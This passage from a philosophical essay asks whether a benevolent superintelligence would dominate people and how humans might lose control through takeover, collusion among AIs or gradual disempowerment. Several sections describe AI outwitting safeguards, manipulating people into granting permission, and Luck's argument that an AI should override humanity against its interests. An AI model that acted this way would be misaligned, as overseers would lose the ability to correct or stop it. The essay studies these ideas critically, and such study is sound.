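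Queloz's commentary on that proposal, *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), points out that the two parties are unequal. The adviser can always tell the user that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions and that what she says today is an outlier. She may find this hard to resist, though it doesn't make the adviser right. In his reply, *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025), Lang accepts this description but sees nothing wrong with it. He argues that she ought to find the same evidence hard to resist if thirty of her friends and relatives had produced it, or if she had found it in her own diaries.

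Lang is right about what she has wanted up to now, because today's statement is one observation against 132. But for how she will live from now on, her present decision has an authority that the earlier ones have lost. In the same way, a decision to leave a church counts even though most people who leave have attended more than 132 times.

Reasoning together also protects her less as the adviser becomes more capable. A superintelligence could probably win the argument whichever side it took, so losing to it would be little evidence that she was wrong. She would have to rely on its honesty and that of whoever built it. Queloz therefore wants political safeguards, including the public's right to contest the norms that advisers work by. Lang supports this in principle, though he thinks an adviser that took in data only from its user would leave outsiders little room to interfere. He admits it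 would be hard to check whether companies had really built such an adviser.

### Leaving people something to decide

Yudkowsky has suggested that a superintelligence should hold back. In *Free to Optimize*, he imagines an AI that wants you to make at least $1,000,000. It forecasts that you will earn $999,750 on your own, so it gives you $250. You seem to have earned 99.975% of the money. But if you were going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen that and given you the full million, so you would have ended up with a million whether or not you worked.

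Now suppose it gives you $1,000,000 whatever you are going to do, and you earn your $999,750 on top. It has given you four thousand times as much but interfered less, because if you had earned nothing, you would have $999,750 less. In the first case, the help undermines your control because it adjusts to cancel out the effects of your choices.

Yudkowsky's solution is for the AI to improve the rules of the world and then stop intervening in individual cases. He compares this to courts following precedent, which lets people predict how a judge will rule and plan accordingly. Similarly, people build aeroplanes that fly by learning how gravity works, not by praying for it to spare them.

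An AI that lets people run their own lives will let some of them make mistakes, such as marrying the wrong person. But Yudkowsky does not want the AI to hold back everywhere. He says that if he were trying to cure cancer, he would not care whether he or the AI found the cure. So the AI would need to know where help is welcome and where it spoils things, and it could presumably judge this better than anyone. People might still prefer to make that judgement themselves, even if they made it badly.

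One option is to reserve certain decisions for people. In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky discusses the Culture, a civilisation in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels whose citizens live for about four hundred years in perfect health and luxury, while superintelligences called Minds run the large ships and population centres. He compares the citizens to the children in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, who supposedly defeat the White Witch but are "just along for the ride", because the lion Aslan does it for them. The Culture tries to justify its easy life by doing good works among less advanced civilisations, but the Minds could do those faster and better too.

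Yudkowsky doesn't think inventing little roles for people would help. He wants superintelligences kept off humanity's playing field altogether, so that people can shape their own destiny. The distinction between information and authority suggests which decisions that field might include. People have the strongest case for keeping decisions such as whom to marry and how to govern themselves, and a much weaker one for keeping the diagnosis of diseases. One commenter on the essay objected that people need the Minds to protect them from anyone who tries to seize power. An AI could protect people's control over the reserved decisions without making the decisions itself, but people would keep that control only as long as the AI went on protecting it.

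Yudkowsky also finds it strange that the Culture's citizens never grow into Minds. Enhancing people until they could think as well as the AI would address the root of the problem, because they could then follow its reasons and catch its mistakes. But another commenter pointed out that somebody would want to become a Mind at once, and could then make everyone else's efforts redundant just as the AI had. It would be odd to hold that person back in the name of human freedom because the others were not ready.

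Enhancement is also a transformative choice. A woman who becomes a thousand times more intelligent overnight has handed her future decisions to someone whose judgement she can't predict, much as if she had given them to an AI. Yudkowsky wants people to grow gradually, which would at least let her decide on each step with a mind not much weaker than the one it would give her.

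## Whether people are free under a benevolent superintelligence

An AI that stayed off humanity's playing field, as Yudkowsky wants, would let people marry whom they liked and govern themselves, but it could still intervene whenever it chose. That power hardly matters if people are free as long as nobody stops them from doing what they want. It matters a great deal under the older, republican idea of freedom, which goes back to the Roman republic. On that view, a Roman slave whose master let him do as he pleased was still unfree, because he could do so only while his master was willing.

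### Sparrow's pets

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that once computers got control, people would survive only as long as the computers allowed it, and that with luck they might "keep us as pets". Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, has said he would like that. The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to the idea in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023). He argues that the pets of kind owners are still pets, and that a superintelligence would enslave people however well it treated them.

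He relies on Philip Pettit, the leading contemporary republican philosopher. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit sets three conditions for one party to dominate another:

1. It is able to interfere with the other.
2. It can do so arbitrarily.
3. The interference would affect choices that the other is in a position to make.

Power is arbitrary if its holder can use it at will, and nothing forces the holder to respect the interests of the people affected, as they themselves see them. It need not be used cruelly or at random. A tax inspector interferes with people, but she need not dominate them if the law limits what she can take and they can appeal. An employer who could sack a woman for her political opinions dominates her, even if he never would. Pettit compares people in the employee's position to a horse on a loose rein, which goes where it likes until the rider decides otherwise.

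A superintelligence could interfere in almost any choice a person makes, so it meets the first and third conditions. Whether it dominates people then depends on whether its power is arbitrary, and Sparrow considers several reasons to think that power would not be arbitrary.

The AI might interfere only for people's own good, but one objection is that it would still be a dictator. Pettit holds that people can be free under a power only if they can contest its decisions and make their objections count.

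An AI might consult people first and carry out what they decide, like a civil service. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he says power must be "hostage to reason", which requires more than listening. If a government fails to convince its citizens, they must be able to stop it and, as a last resort, overthrow it. People could not overthrow a superintelligence. Writers who worry about superintelligence generally assume it could outwit any attempt to limit its power, which is why they want it to be friendly.

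The AI might also have wanted to serve humanity from the start and have no wish ever to change. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He still thinks people would be unfree, because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if it *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. He questions whether such a machine would count as an agent and whether anyone could build it. Fixed motives would also be dangerous if the machine's idea of people's interests differed from their own.

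Pettit's rough test for whether people are free is the eyeball test. Free citizens can look each other in the eye without fear or deference, even if one is much richer than the other. Sparrow expects people to fail this test with a superintelligence. They would try to please it, as dogs and cats try to please whoever feeds them, and would find it harder to make plans while worrying about how it might react.

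In Pettit's latest statement of the test, *Domination and Subordination* (2026), people pass if the other party's power gives them no *good reason* for fear or deference, regardless of how they feel. A contented pet can therefore fail, and so could Wozniak, even if he did not worry at all.

### Luck's God

Morgan Luck's reply, *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), begins by explaining why Sparrow's claim matters. People board planes despite the small chance of a crash because they will probably arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, they would stay at home without asking about the odds. If Sparrow is right about the best case for superintelligence, people can likewise decide against building it without working out the odds of a worse outcome.

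Luck reconstructs the argument roughly as follows. We should want to be free, so we should not want anything to dominate us. A friendly superintelligence would dominate us, so we should not want one to exist. Luck points out that God would dominate us too, so anyone who accepts the argument should also hope that God does not exist. This is awkward for people who would like God to exist, whether or not they believe in God.

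He borrows a philosophical conception of God from Richard Swinburne, and does not mean the God who let Job's children die. This God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, in the sense that nothing irrational influences him. He would be perfectly good, because he would know which action was best and nothing would distract him from doing it. He might never intervene in the world, but he would have to be able to.

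Luck looks for a difference that would let Sparrow's argument count against the AI but not against God. He goes through Sparrow's points in turn:

- **Benevolence:** God would interfere only for good reasons and would understand people's interests better than they do. But they would have no control over what he did, and Pettit treats even well-meant interference of that kind as domination.
- **Consultation:** God might ask people's opinion before flooding the world. They still could not remove him from power if they disliked his decision.
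- **Fixed motives:** Sparrow doubts that a machine unable to want certain things would be an agent. Luck answers that a decent person is unable to want to torture a child for fun, and is an agent all the same. God cannot want anything immoral or irrational, and few people conclude that he isn't an agent.
- **The eyeball test:** People are even less God's equals than they would be a superintelligence's.

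Luck finds no difference that helps, so he questions whether we should want to be completely free. He imagines two futures in which new technology makes humanity so decadent and fearful that it decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxuries. In the first, the AI cannot act against humanity's interests, and humanity destroys or subjugates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against those interests when that is right, and it stops the attack. Luck prefers the second future, even though its AI dominates people. He concludes that we should want to be "optimally" free, meaning as free as possible while something can still interfere with us for the right reasons.

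Luck supports his view with an argument from the political philosopher Anca Gheaus. She argues that parents need some power to interfere arbitrarily in their children's lives to bring them up well, but should dominate them no more than good care requires. Luck concludes only that domination is sometimes permissible, not that adults are like children. He would also have the AI leave some faults uncorrected. It should step in when a parent burns a child with a cigarette, but not when a parent scolds a child a little too harshly.

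The parallel with God has no force against people who are willing to call God a tyrant, as some atheists do. It also depends on God's goodness, which Swinburne derives from God's other attributes. A superintelligence's goodness would not follow from its intelligence in the same way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that philosophers dispute whether sufficiently intelligent beings would converge on the same moral insights, and that an AI that had them might not act on them. Luck also concedes at the end of his paper that he is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate us.

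His alien example is stronger than it looks. A republican can say that police and courts also stop people from harming others, without dominating anyone, because citizens control them. But in Luck's story humanity as a whole has gone bad, so any safeguard in human hands would fail. The example shows that leaving final control with humanity could harm others. It gives less support for power over people who are harming nobody. The parenting example is weaker, because parents are supposed to prepare their children to do without them, and the AI's power would be permanent.

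Luck does not dispute Sparrow's view on whether people would be free, and accepts that they would have less freedom, but denies that losing it would be bad if the right kind of agent took it away.

### Capacity or likelihood

Sparrow thinks people lose freedom when another has power over them, even if that power is unlikely to be used. The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that on such a view nobody could be free. A thousand of your neighbours could overpower you if they joined forces. If that possibility is enough for domination, they already dominate you, and so would any group strong enough to protect you from them.

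Pettit answers that the neighbours don't dominate you, because no agent with this power exists yet, although one could form. But a group of hostile racists in a café dominates a stranger as soon as she walks in, if each of them knows that the others would back him up in taunting her or ordering her out. They dominate her even if they let her drink her coffee in peace.

By the same reasoning, an uncontrollable superintelligence that somebody might build in ten years dominates nobody today. Once it is running and knows what it can do, it dominates people however kind it is. Pettit can therefore hold that a benevolent superintelligence would dominate people without concluding that domination is everywhere. How likely the AI is to use its power is a separate concern. People would be in more danger under an unpredictable AI than under a steady one, but on Pettit's view they would be dominated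 in both cases.

Pettit accepts imperfect protection, however. He allows that the fear of ostracism may be enough to stop a rich man from abusing his power, so that his poorer neighbours have no good reason to defer to him. If that fear can protect people adequately, why couldn't the settled kindness of a superintelligence, which might be much more reliable? The best answer is that the rich man is restrained by other people, whom he does not control, while the AI is restrained only by its own kindness.

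Pettit uses the married couple in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* to show that goodwill is not enough for freedom. The law and customs of the time give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Even if he were entirely well disposed towards her and regretted having that power, he would still dominate her. But Torvald could change his mind, so the example has less force against an AI that could never change its own. Sparrow accepts that such an AI would leave people free. In practice, people would have great trouble telling whether the AI they lived under was incapable of turning on them.

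Kolodny has a different account of what is wrong with having a master. He thinks people have a claim against subordination, which he defines as ranking beneath another person. As Pettit reads him, Torvald could end Nora's subordination by refusing to use or endorse his power. Kolodny also holds that only a natural person can be anyone's superior, so a state cannot subordinate its citizens, though its officials can. He was not writing about AI, but his view seems to imply that people ruled by a kind superintelligence could not complain of subordination, except to any humans who controlled it.

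Whether Sparrow is right may therefore depend on whether slavery was so bad because slaves were at their master's mercy or because they ranked below him. With human masters the two nearly always went together. A superintelligence could have everyone at its mercy without any person ranking above another. That would spare people the insult of lower rank, but they would be no better able to protect themselves.

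### Permission and rival AIs

A superintelligence that cannot act without human authorisation might avoid dominating people. But if it needs a signed order before it does anything outside its data centre, and only a few ministers can sign, those ministers dominate everyone else. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* describes a scenario in which the American defence research agency DARPA builds the first superintelligence and the official in charge of training it decides to seize power. The president could send the army to take the data centres, but the AI would defeat the army. To protect everyone, the power to authorise or refuse the AI's actions would have to belong to the public, under rules that no small group could change.

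Permission would also have to be hard for the AI to get. Pettit counts deception and manipulation as kinds of interference, so an AI that could talk people into permitting anything would dominate them nearly as much as one that didn't need their permission. Rost (2026) makes the same point in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* about formal emergency powers to overrule an AI, which are worth little if people can't use them in practice.

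Rost compares a superintelligence with a role in government to a central bank. Legislators may not follow a bank governor's reasoning, but they can question him, see whether he has met his inflation target and replace him if he has not. When one of these checks is weak, the others can make up for it. But all of them require legislators who can judge the bank's performance for themselves. Legislators would lose that ability with an AI far beyond their understanding, and all the checks would weaken together.

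AIs that always defer to humans would also be easier to nudge into unsafe behaviour, according to *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026). The paper describes a dilemma between these subordinate AIs, which would give some humans more control, and AIs with good characters of their own. If virtuous AIs became powerful enough, people would no longer fully control whether they continued to flourish. Luck's benign dominator is a virtuous AI. Republicans have reason to prefer a subordinate one and accept the risk that the humans who control it will misuse it.

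Several AIs that checked one another might do better than one. Rost thinks any workable arrangement would probably need this. *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* reaches a hopeful result even for greedy, misaligned AIs, using a simple model in which they take less from people who can flee to a rival. But although being able to leave would get people better terms, they would still be ruled by an AI.

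It matters whether people or only AIs do the checking. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on constitutions for advanced AI, cites the Greek historian Polybius, who credited Rome's stability to the power of its consuls, senate and popular assemblies to check each other. The assemblies consisted of citizens, so citizens did some of the checking. If only AIs did it, one AI might stop another from harming people, but people would then depend on the protector's goodwill. The AIs could also come to an understanding. Like the customers in the café, they would jointly dominate people once each knew that the others would go along, which superintelligences could presumably find out quickly.

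Rival AIs would do more for freedom if people could direct them, for instance if a court could order one AI to block another. According to Pettit, a state dominates its citizens if it can fence them in, single some out for worse treatment, or choose its laws regardless of what they think. He also proposes a "tough-luck test", by which a woman who finds a prison going up behind her house should have good reason to think that she was merely unlucky, and that the authorities would have put it there even without any ill will towards her.

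An AI that governed people would have to meet the same standards. The woman would need a way to check its explanation without relying on the AI itself, and a way to get the decision reversed if the explanation was false. Another AI might check it for her, if she had good grounds to trust that AI. Rost doubts that existing theory is enough even to define what it would mean for people to contest the decisions of something so much more capable than they are, but he leaves open whether new theories and institutions could solve the problem.

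### The gap in power

The republican remedy for domination by today's AI is fairly clear. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI already subjects its users to arbitrary power, but people run the companies responsible, and the law can hold those people to account. Rost observes that institutional reform no longer addresses the source of domination when that source is the gap in capability between humans and AI.

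The same gap makes human effort redundant. A machine that can find a cure no doctor would have thought of can probably also find a way around a safeguard no engineer thought to strengthen. Engineers could make it safer by confining it to a short list of approved responses, but it would then be far less useful, because people want a superintelligence mainly for plans they could not make themselves. So redundancy and domination are likely to arrive at roughly the same time, though neither causes the other.

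Redundancy and domination can also occur separately. Slaveholders dominated people whose labour they badly needed. Bostrom thinks ordinary software could in principle do every task. Such software would make human effort redundant without dominating anyone, though its owner might dominate people. If a superintelligence decided to let people grow their own food again, their work would matter, but they would be farming with its permission. If people could reliably overrule the superintelligence, they would be free, even though it still wouldn't need their work.

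If the farm owner had no police to call on, she would still get her barley every spring, but Pettit would say that her staff dominated her. She would have moved towards the pet's corner of the two-by-two table of effort and control without noticing any change in her day. Bostrom's utopians may already be there, because he assumes that their AI does what they ask, but not that they could make it do so if it stopped.

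A superintelligence that people cannot check therefore leaves them unfree by Pettit's test, even if it is aligned. Alignment makes it less likely to use its power against them but does not give them a way to stop it. Torvald cannot free Nora by being kind to her, but he could campaign to change the law that gives him power over her. Similarly, an aligned superintelligence could help people build institutions able to overrule it, while a misaligned one that had seized power would have little reason to.

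## Whether people who are not needed can keep power over time

The farm owner can be idle and still give orders because the police would come if her staff disobeyed. They would come partly because the government that employs them needs people like her. It wants their taxes, would want their sons as soldiers in a war, and would rather not face widespread anger among farmers. So being useless on her own farm does her little harm as long as people in general are useful to those in power, which they would not be in a solved world. Being useful is different from having control, but people may have kept control largely because they were useful.

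Usefulness brings power only when people can withhold what they supply, which enslaved people could seldom do. Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014), in *The Political Resource Curse*, apply this to taxes. If taxpayers can move their businesses abroad or hide their earnings, a ruler who depends on their taxes has to promise them something in return. Democratic institutions make that promise believable because they let taxpayers punish a ruler who breaks it.

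Suppose a government raises £100 billion a year, £80 billion of it from taxes on wages. If half the workforce went on strike for a year, the government would lose £40 billion. Now suppose AI companies pay £95 billion of the tax and wage earners only £5 billion. The same strike would put little pressure on the government, because it would lose only £2.5 billion and machines would keep the hospitals open.

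### The economy, the state and culture

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without people and so have to meet at least some human needs. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society without it. AI could end it if firms, governments and individuals kept choosing AI over people because it did the job better. This would not require a sudden leap in ability or a plot by the machines.

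In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and pay for labour has made up around 60% for over a century. The economy therefore consists largely of people making things for other people. Farmers, shippers and baristas provide a woman's coffee because she pays for it, and she has money because somebody wants her work. If machines did all the work, she would need another source of income. She would also lose the power to strike, or to refuse to work for a company she thought harmful, because the company could run without her.

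A firm that wanted to keep people in charge would struggle to compete. Having a person check every decision would make it slower than a rival that let AI decide alone. The firm can copy an AI worker, but training a human takes years, and it pays payroll taxes only on the human. The expectation of automation also speeds up the shift to AI, because few people will train for ten years for a job that a machine may soon do.

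Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome in which people live on dividends or state payments and may grow richer, while the share of the economy that responds to their wishes shrinks towards nothing. In a harsh outcome they also describe, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities in an economy that looks wealthy.

The state depends on people for taxes, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence made states more responsive. A government that needed skilled workers and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs policemen who will obey him. A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd may refuse because his cousin is in it, but an armed drone has no such reason to refuse. A government with automated forces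 and surveillance would have less to fear from its own troops, and could stop a protest before it formed.

Elections might continue, but ministers would ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law said, and the state would lose less by ignoring voters than it does now. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes this as formal authority persisting after effective influence has disappeared.

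Culture also depends on people, though less obviously. Customs and beliefs have always needed people to pass them on, which limited the harm they could do, because a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. A belief that AIs could spread by themselves would not have that limit. Human culture might also flourish but have little influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

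*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that this could begin well before AI works alone. People working without AI would first compete with people using AI assistants. If those using AI won because they were more efficient, but had let the AI's values displace their own, a growing share of important work would express values that people working without AI would not have put into it.

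The economy, the state and culture may not be able to correct each other, because solving a problem in one can make people more dependent on another. If people lost their wages, for example, the state could tax AI and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on the state for their food when it no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden.

Influence also spreads from one system to another. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to sway governments and public opinion, and AI companies could do the same. Laws that favoured AI would bring these companies more profit to spend on persuasion, and a public fond of its AI companions might welcome those laws.

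Governments might not be rich during this change. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models a fall in labour's share of income, which worsens the deficit because governments tax labour more heavily than capital. Public services also become relatively expensive, since they employ many people and automate slowly. A government short of money would have to tax the owners of AI or borrow from people with capital, which would give it reason to listen to them rather than to workers.

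### States that live on oil

No country has yet had an economy that does not need people, but some governments rely largely on oil revenue, which takes very few workers to produce. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. If paying taxes helps give citizens a say in government, people in rentier states should have less say.

Whether they do is disputed. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, examined records going back to 1800 and found no general tendency for natural resources to keep countries undemocratic. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, went back to the same data and split it by period. They counted a country as an oil producer if its output was worth more than $100 per person a year, and compared the yearly chance of a transition to democracy:

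| Period | Without oil | With oil |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–2002 | 1.23% | 1.58% |
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

Only the gap after 1980 is statistically significant. It is even wider for countries that produced more than $500 worth per person, where the chance was 0.74%, compared with 3.51% elsewhere.

Andersen and Ross explain the timing by who received the money. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms, and by one estimate the governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Andersen and Ross admit that they cannot prove this was the cause, but it fits the bargaining account well, because oil helped a dictator only once he could spend the proceeds without asking anyone for taxes.

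Andersen and Ross also think Haber and Menaldo made the wrong comparison. Oil countries became somewhat more democratic over time, but countries without oil did so much faster. Still, Andersen and Ross estimate that oil accounts for only about 3% of the variation in democracy scores within oil-producing countries since the mid-1980s, though they think their method understates the effect.

Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, judge that researchers are perhaps further from agreement on oil's political effects than they were a decade earlier. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, also find no consensus on whether oil harms democracy in general, but see substantial evidence that it stabilises authoritarian rule.

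That narrower claim matches what Wiens and colleagues found in data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. Dependence on resource revenue made autocracies less likely to become democratic, but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. Norway, Canada and Britain already had institutions that could hold a government to account when they found their large oil reserves. Guyana made an enormous discovery much more recently, and Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* concludes that oil has not fundamentally transformed politics there. So people who have a say before the money arrives may well keep it. However, a commenter on *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series that compares AI with oil, pointed out that Norway and the Congo differ in too many other ways to show that institutions made the difference.

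Oil states also show that people can lose influence without becoming poor. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman spend oil money on healthcare, schools and public jobs for their citizens, though Saudis can't vote out their king. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens, asserts that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman.

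AI could weaken citizens more than oil has, because oil states still need human soldiers, police and clerks. But an oil field stays valuable for decades, while a rival with a better model can overtake an AI company in months. The company's owners might therefore be less secure than an oil-rich king and need allies more.

### Rights without usefulness

Pensioners, small children and idle heirs show that people can have rights without being useful. Nobody needs an idle heir's labour, but her bank must still let her withdraw her money.

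The usual reply is that these people live among others who are useful. The officials who would have to cancel the pensions have parents and expect to be old themselves, and children will grow up to work. If nobody were useful, nobody would have useful relatives to protect them. The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that rights must collapse. People also respect pensioners' rights because they think it is right, and an obedient AI could enforce those rights as reliably as the police if whoever commanded it wanted them enforced.

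*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique that its writer describes as very rough, makes a stronger case that owners could keep power. Even if wages disappear, somebody will own the machines. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to people who own capital. If AIs do earn wages, competition from cheap new copies may push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax more than half of what they earned. Owners with good AI advisers could invest as well as anyone. They would also still be the customers, so the companies that produced culture would have to please them.

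Ownership has not always been enough to keep power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Most people own too little to live on, and even those who live on dividends depend on a state willing to enforce their property rights. If they lose their shares, they have nothing to fall back on, whereas a worker who loses her savings can earn more.

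The critique accepts that wealth would become highly concentrated. As a remedy, it suggests that the state use taxes on AI to give everyone capital, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. People would then not depend on the state deciding every year to support them. But the state would have to set this up while it still had a reason to.

AI might defend people's interests directly. If everyone had an AI assistant aligned with them, it could read legislation too long for them to read, warn them of what they stood to lose and bargain on their behalf. Kulveit and colleagues include such AI delegates among their proposals. A delegate would help people who had power but could not keep up with events, though it would do less for people with nothing to bargain with.

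People might not get honest delegates either. The critique describes a hypothetical market in which customers prefer assistants that flatter them and their political side. Developers stop selling AI that tells the truth about certain subjects because it makes them look bad, and they eventually believe their own publicity. No AI in this story seeks power, and engineers know how to build a truthful one, but nobody with enough influence wants it. The critique calls the story coherent but not very likely, since employees would have strong reasons to want truthful AI for themselves.

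A more familiar answer is to settle the law in advance. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses human-owned companies through which AIs could act, argues that the protections against political disempowerment are political, because humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The democracies that survived finding oil give this some support. But their constitutions were still enforced by human officials and soldiers, who could refuse an unlawful order. If machines did those jobs, a constitution would need some other means of enforcement, such as military AI that would not obey a president whom the courts had ruled against. Limits on AI are also expensive, so firms would try to evade them, and countries without them might become the most powerful.

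Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes too little resistance. The paper's feedback loops all make matters worse, whereas real societies notice what is happening to them and react. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks that the professionals whom AI displaces may be better placed to organise than the weavers were. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths, while Kulveit and colleagues foresee a global and permanent loss of power.

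These are good reasons to doubt that the outcome is inevitable. But the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and the writers had leverage because the studios still needed scripts. Resistance of this kind works best before people become redundant. The critique suggests that a gradual danger can wait, since people will understand it better and have better AI to help them once it has begun. They may, but by then they will also have less to bargain with. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence, so it matters a good deal which of those means they use up or give away while they wait.

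### A few people or nobody

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* agrees that a state with no need for its citizens might stop serving them, but expects the citizens' power to pass to a small number of capital owners, executives and officials. This group could gain power without a coup, by letting markets and politics take their course while everyone else became less important.

The critique argues that this small group would probably not lose power too, unless its AI was misaligned. Its members would have truthful superintelligent advisers to warn them, and the group would be small enough for them to strike a deal with one another. As a guess, the critique puts the chance of everybody losing power despite aligned AI at about a tenth of the chance of either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

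Kulveit and colleagues are less confident that those at the top would be in charge. In their account, every AI may follow its own instructions while society as a whole drifts away from what anyone wants. Decision-makers who resist the pressure to automate lose their positions to others who do not, as a chief executive might if she insisted on slow human judgement. A large institution's AIs might also serve its rules and targets rather than any person in it. The British tax authority collects revenue in the king's name, but he does not decide how the government spends it. In the same way, AIs might govern in the name of a future president who does not make the decisions.

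Kings noticed when they were losing power, however. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was beheaded. Powerful people with excellent advice would probably fight too, or reach an agreement with each other. For power to pass to nobody, they would have to be unable to stop competing, no longer want control, or rely on AI that was less loyal than they thought. Concentration of power seems more likely because it requires only that they look after themselves.

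If a dozen people commanded the AI, some humans would still have control, but most people would not. Even if the AI were perfectly aligned with the dozen, everyone else would depend on what the dozen chose to allow. If nobody commanded it, no ruler would profit from other people's weakness, but people would also have no ruler to petition or shame, and nobody could decide to hand power back. A small group could at least choose to restore elections, though it could also be cruel in ways that an indifferent system would have no reason to be.

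So redundancy can cause people to lose control even when every AI does what it is told, because obedience does not determine who gives the orders or what pressures they are under. The oil evidence suggests that strong institutions can resist this tendency. The danger is greatest during the transition, when people are losing their leverage and have not yet secured their position without it. *Deep Utopia* begins after the transition. Bostrom supposes that the world is well governed and that people have kept their say even though their labour has lost its value.

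## Comparing aligned AI with misaligned AI that spares people

For people alive today, who cannot choose to start in Bostrom's well-governed world, building superintelligence is a gamble. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers whether they should want to take it. He thinks the gamble is more like risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette, the common comparison, because 170,000 people die every day and nearly everyone now alive will die within decades.

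His simplest model compares how long people would live with and without superintelligence. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. He assumes that if superintelligence succeeds, medicine will hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 1 in 1,400 each year, so people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, each person's expected remaining life is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97%.

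Bostrom then allows for life being better or worse afterwards. Launching increases quality-adjusted life expectancy if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If life becomes twice as good, the cut-off rises to 98.6%. If it becomes half as good, the cut-off falls only to 94.3%. Quality has little effect on the cut-off because lives become so much longer. But if superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off is 33% with no change in quality, and halving the quality makes launching worse than not launching, even with no risk.

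Bostrom's more elaborate models include the option of waiting while safety research reduces the danger. In these models, the best delay is usually short, often months or a few years, and preferably comes after developers have a system they can test. He says this analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

### Well-being and preferences

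The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the paper's attitude reckless. He objects that it counts only people now alive and considers almost nothing about them except their well-being, though they also have preferences about what happens. He doubts that many people would accept a 95% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, or even a 20% or 1% risk, for the chance to live to 1,000. He considers it paternalistic to answer that they are confused about what they really want, and he does not favour paternalism that offers people very long lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone.

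Some of this reluctance may be ordinary caution about large gambles, which Bostrom models by giving extra years less weight the more years a person already has. He finds that people should then wait somewhat longer. But people may also care about things other than the length and quality of their own lives. A mother who wants her great-grandchildren to be born has a preference that the calculation leaves out, however cautious it assumes she is.

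The objection matters even more for control than for lifespan. If quality of life means only how life feels, a well-kept pet may score as highly as its owner, and people could lose control of the world without their score falling. Losing control can lower the score only if the score also reflects what people want, or if being in control is good for them whether or not they notice it.

### Adding survivors to the calculation

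Bostrom's models assume that a failed launch kills everyone. In his conclusion, he says people could tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment than of extinction, plausibly as high as 100%, because a misaligned AI might not kill them all. For example, if the AI were certain to be misaligned but each person had a 3% chance of being spared and living 1,400 more years at today's quality of life, launching it would give them 42 expected years, compared with 40 if it were not launched.

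We can extend his model to compare aligned AI with misaligned AI that spares people. The extension is not Bostrom's, and the quality figures are invented to show how the comparison works. Let qA be the quality of life under aligned AI, qM the quality of life under a misaligned AI that spares people, and s the chance that a misaligned AI spares any given person. A life with both control and purpose scores 1. If survivors live equally long in both futures, aligning the AI is worth

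1,400 × (qA − s × qM)

quality-adjusted years to each person. Suppose that losing control takes 0.5 off the quality of life and losing purpose takes off 0.1.

| What people lose | qA | qM | Gain if s = 1 | Gain if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, under misaligned AI only | 1 | 0.5 | 700 | 1,050 |
| Control, under both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 350 |
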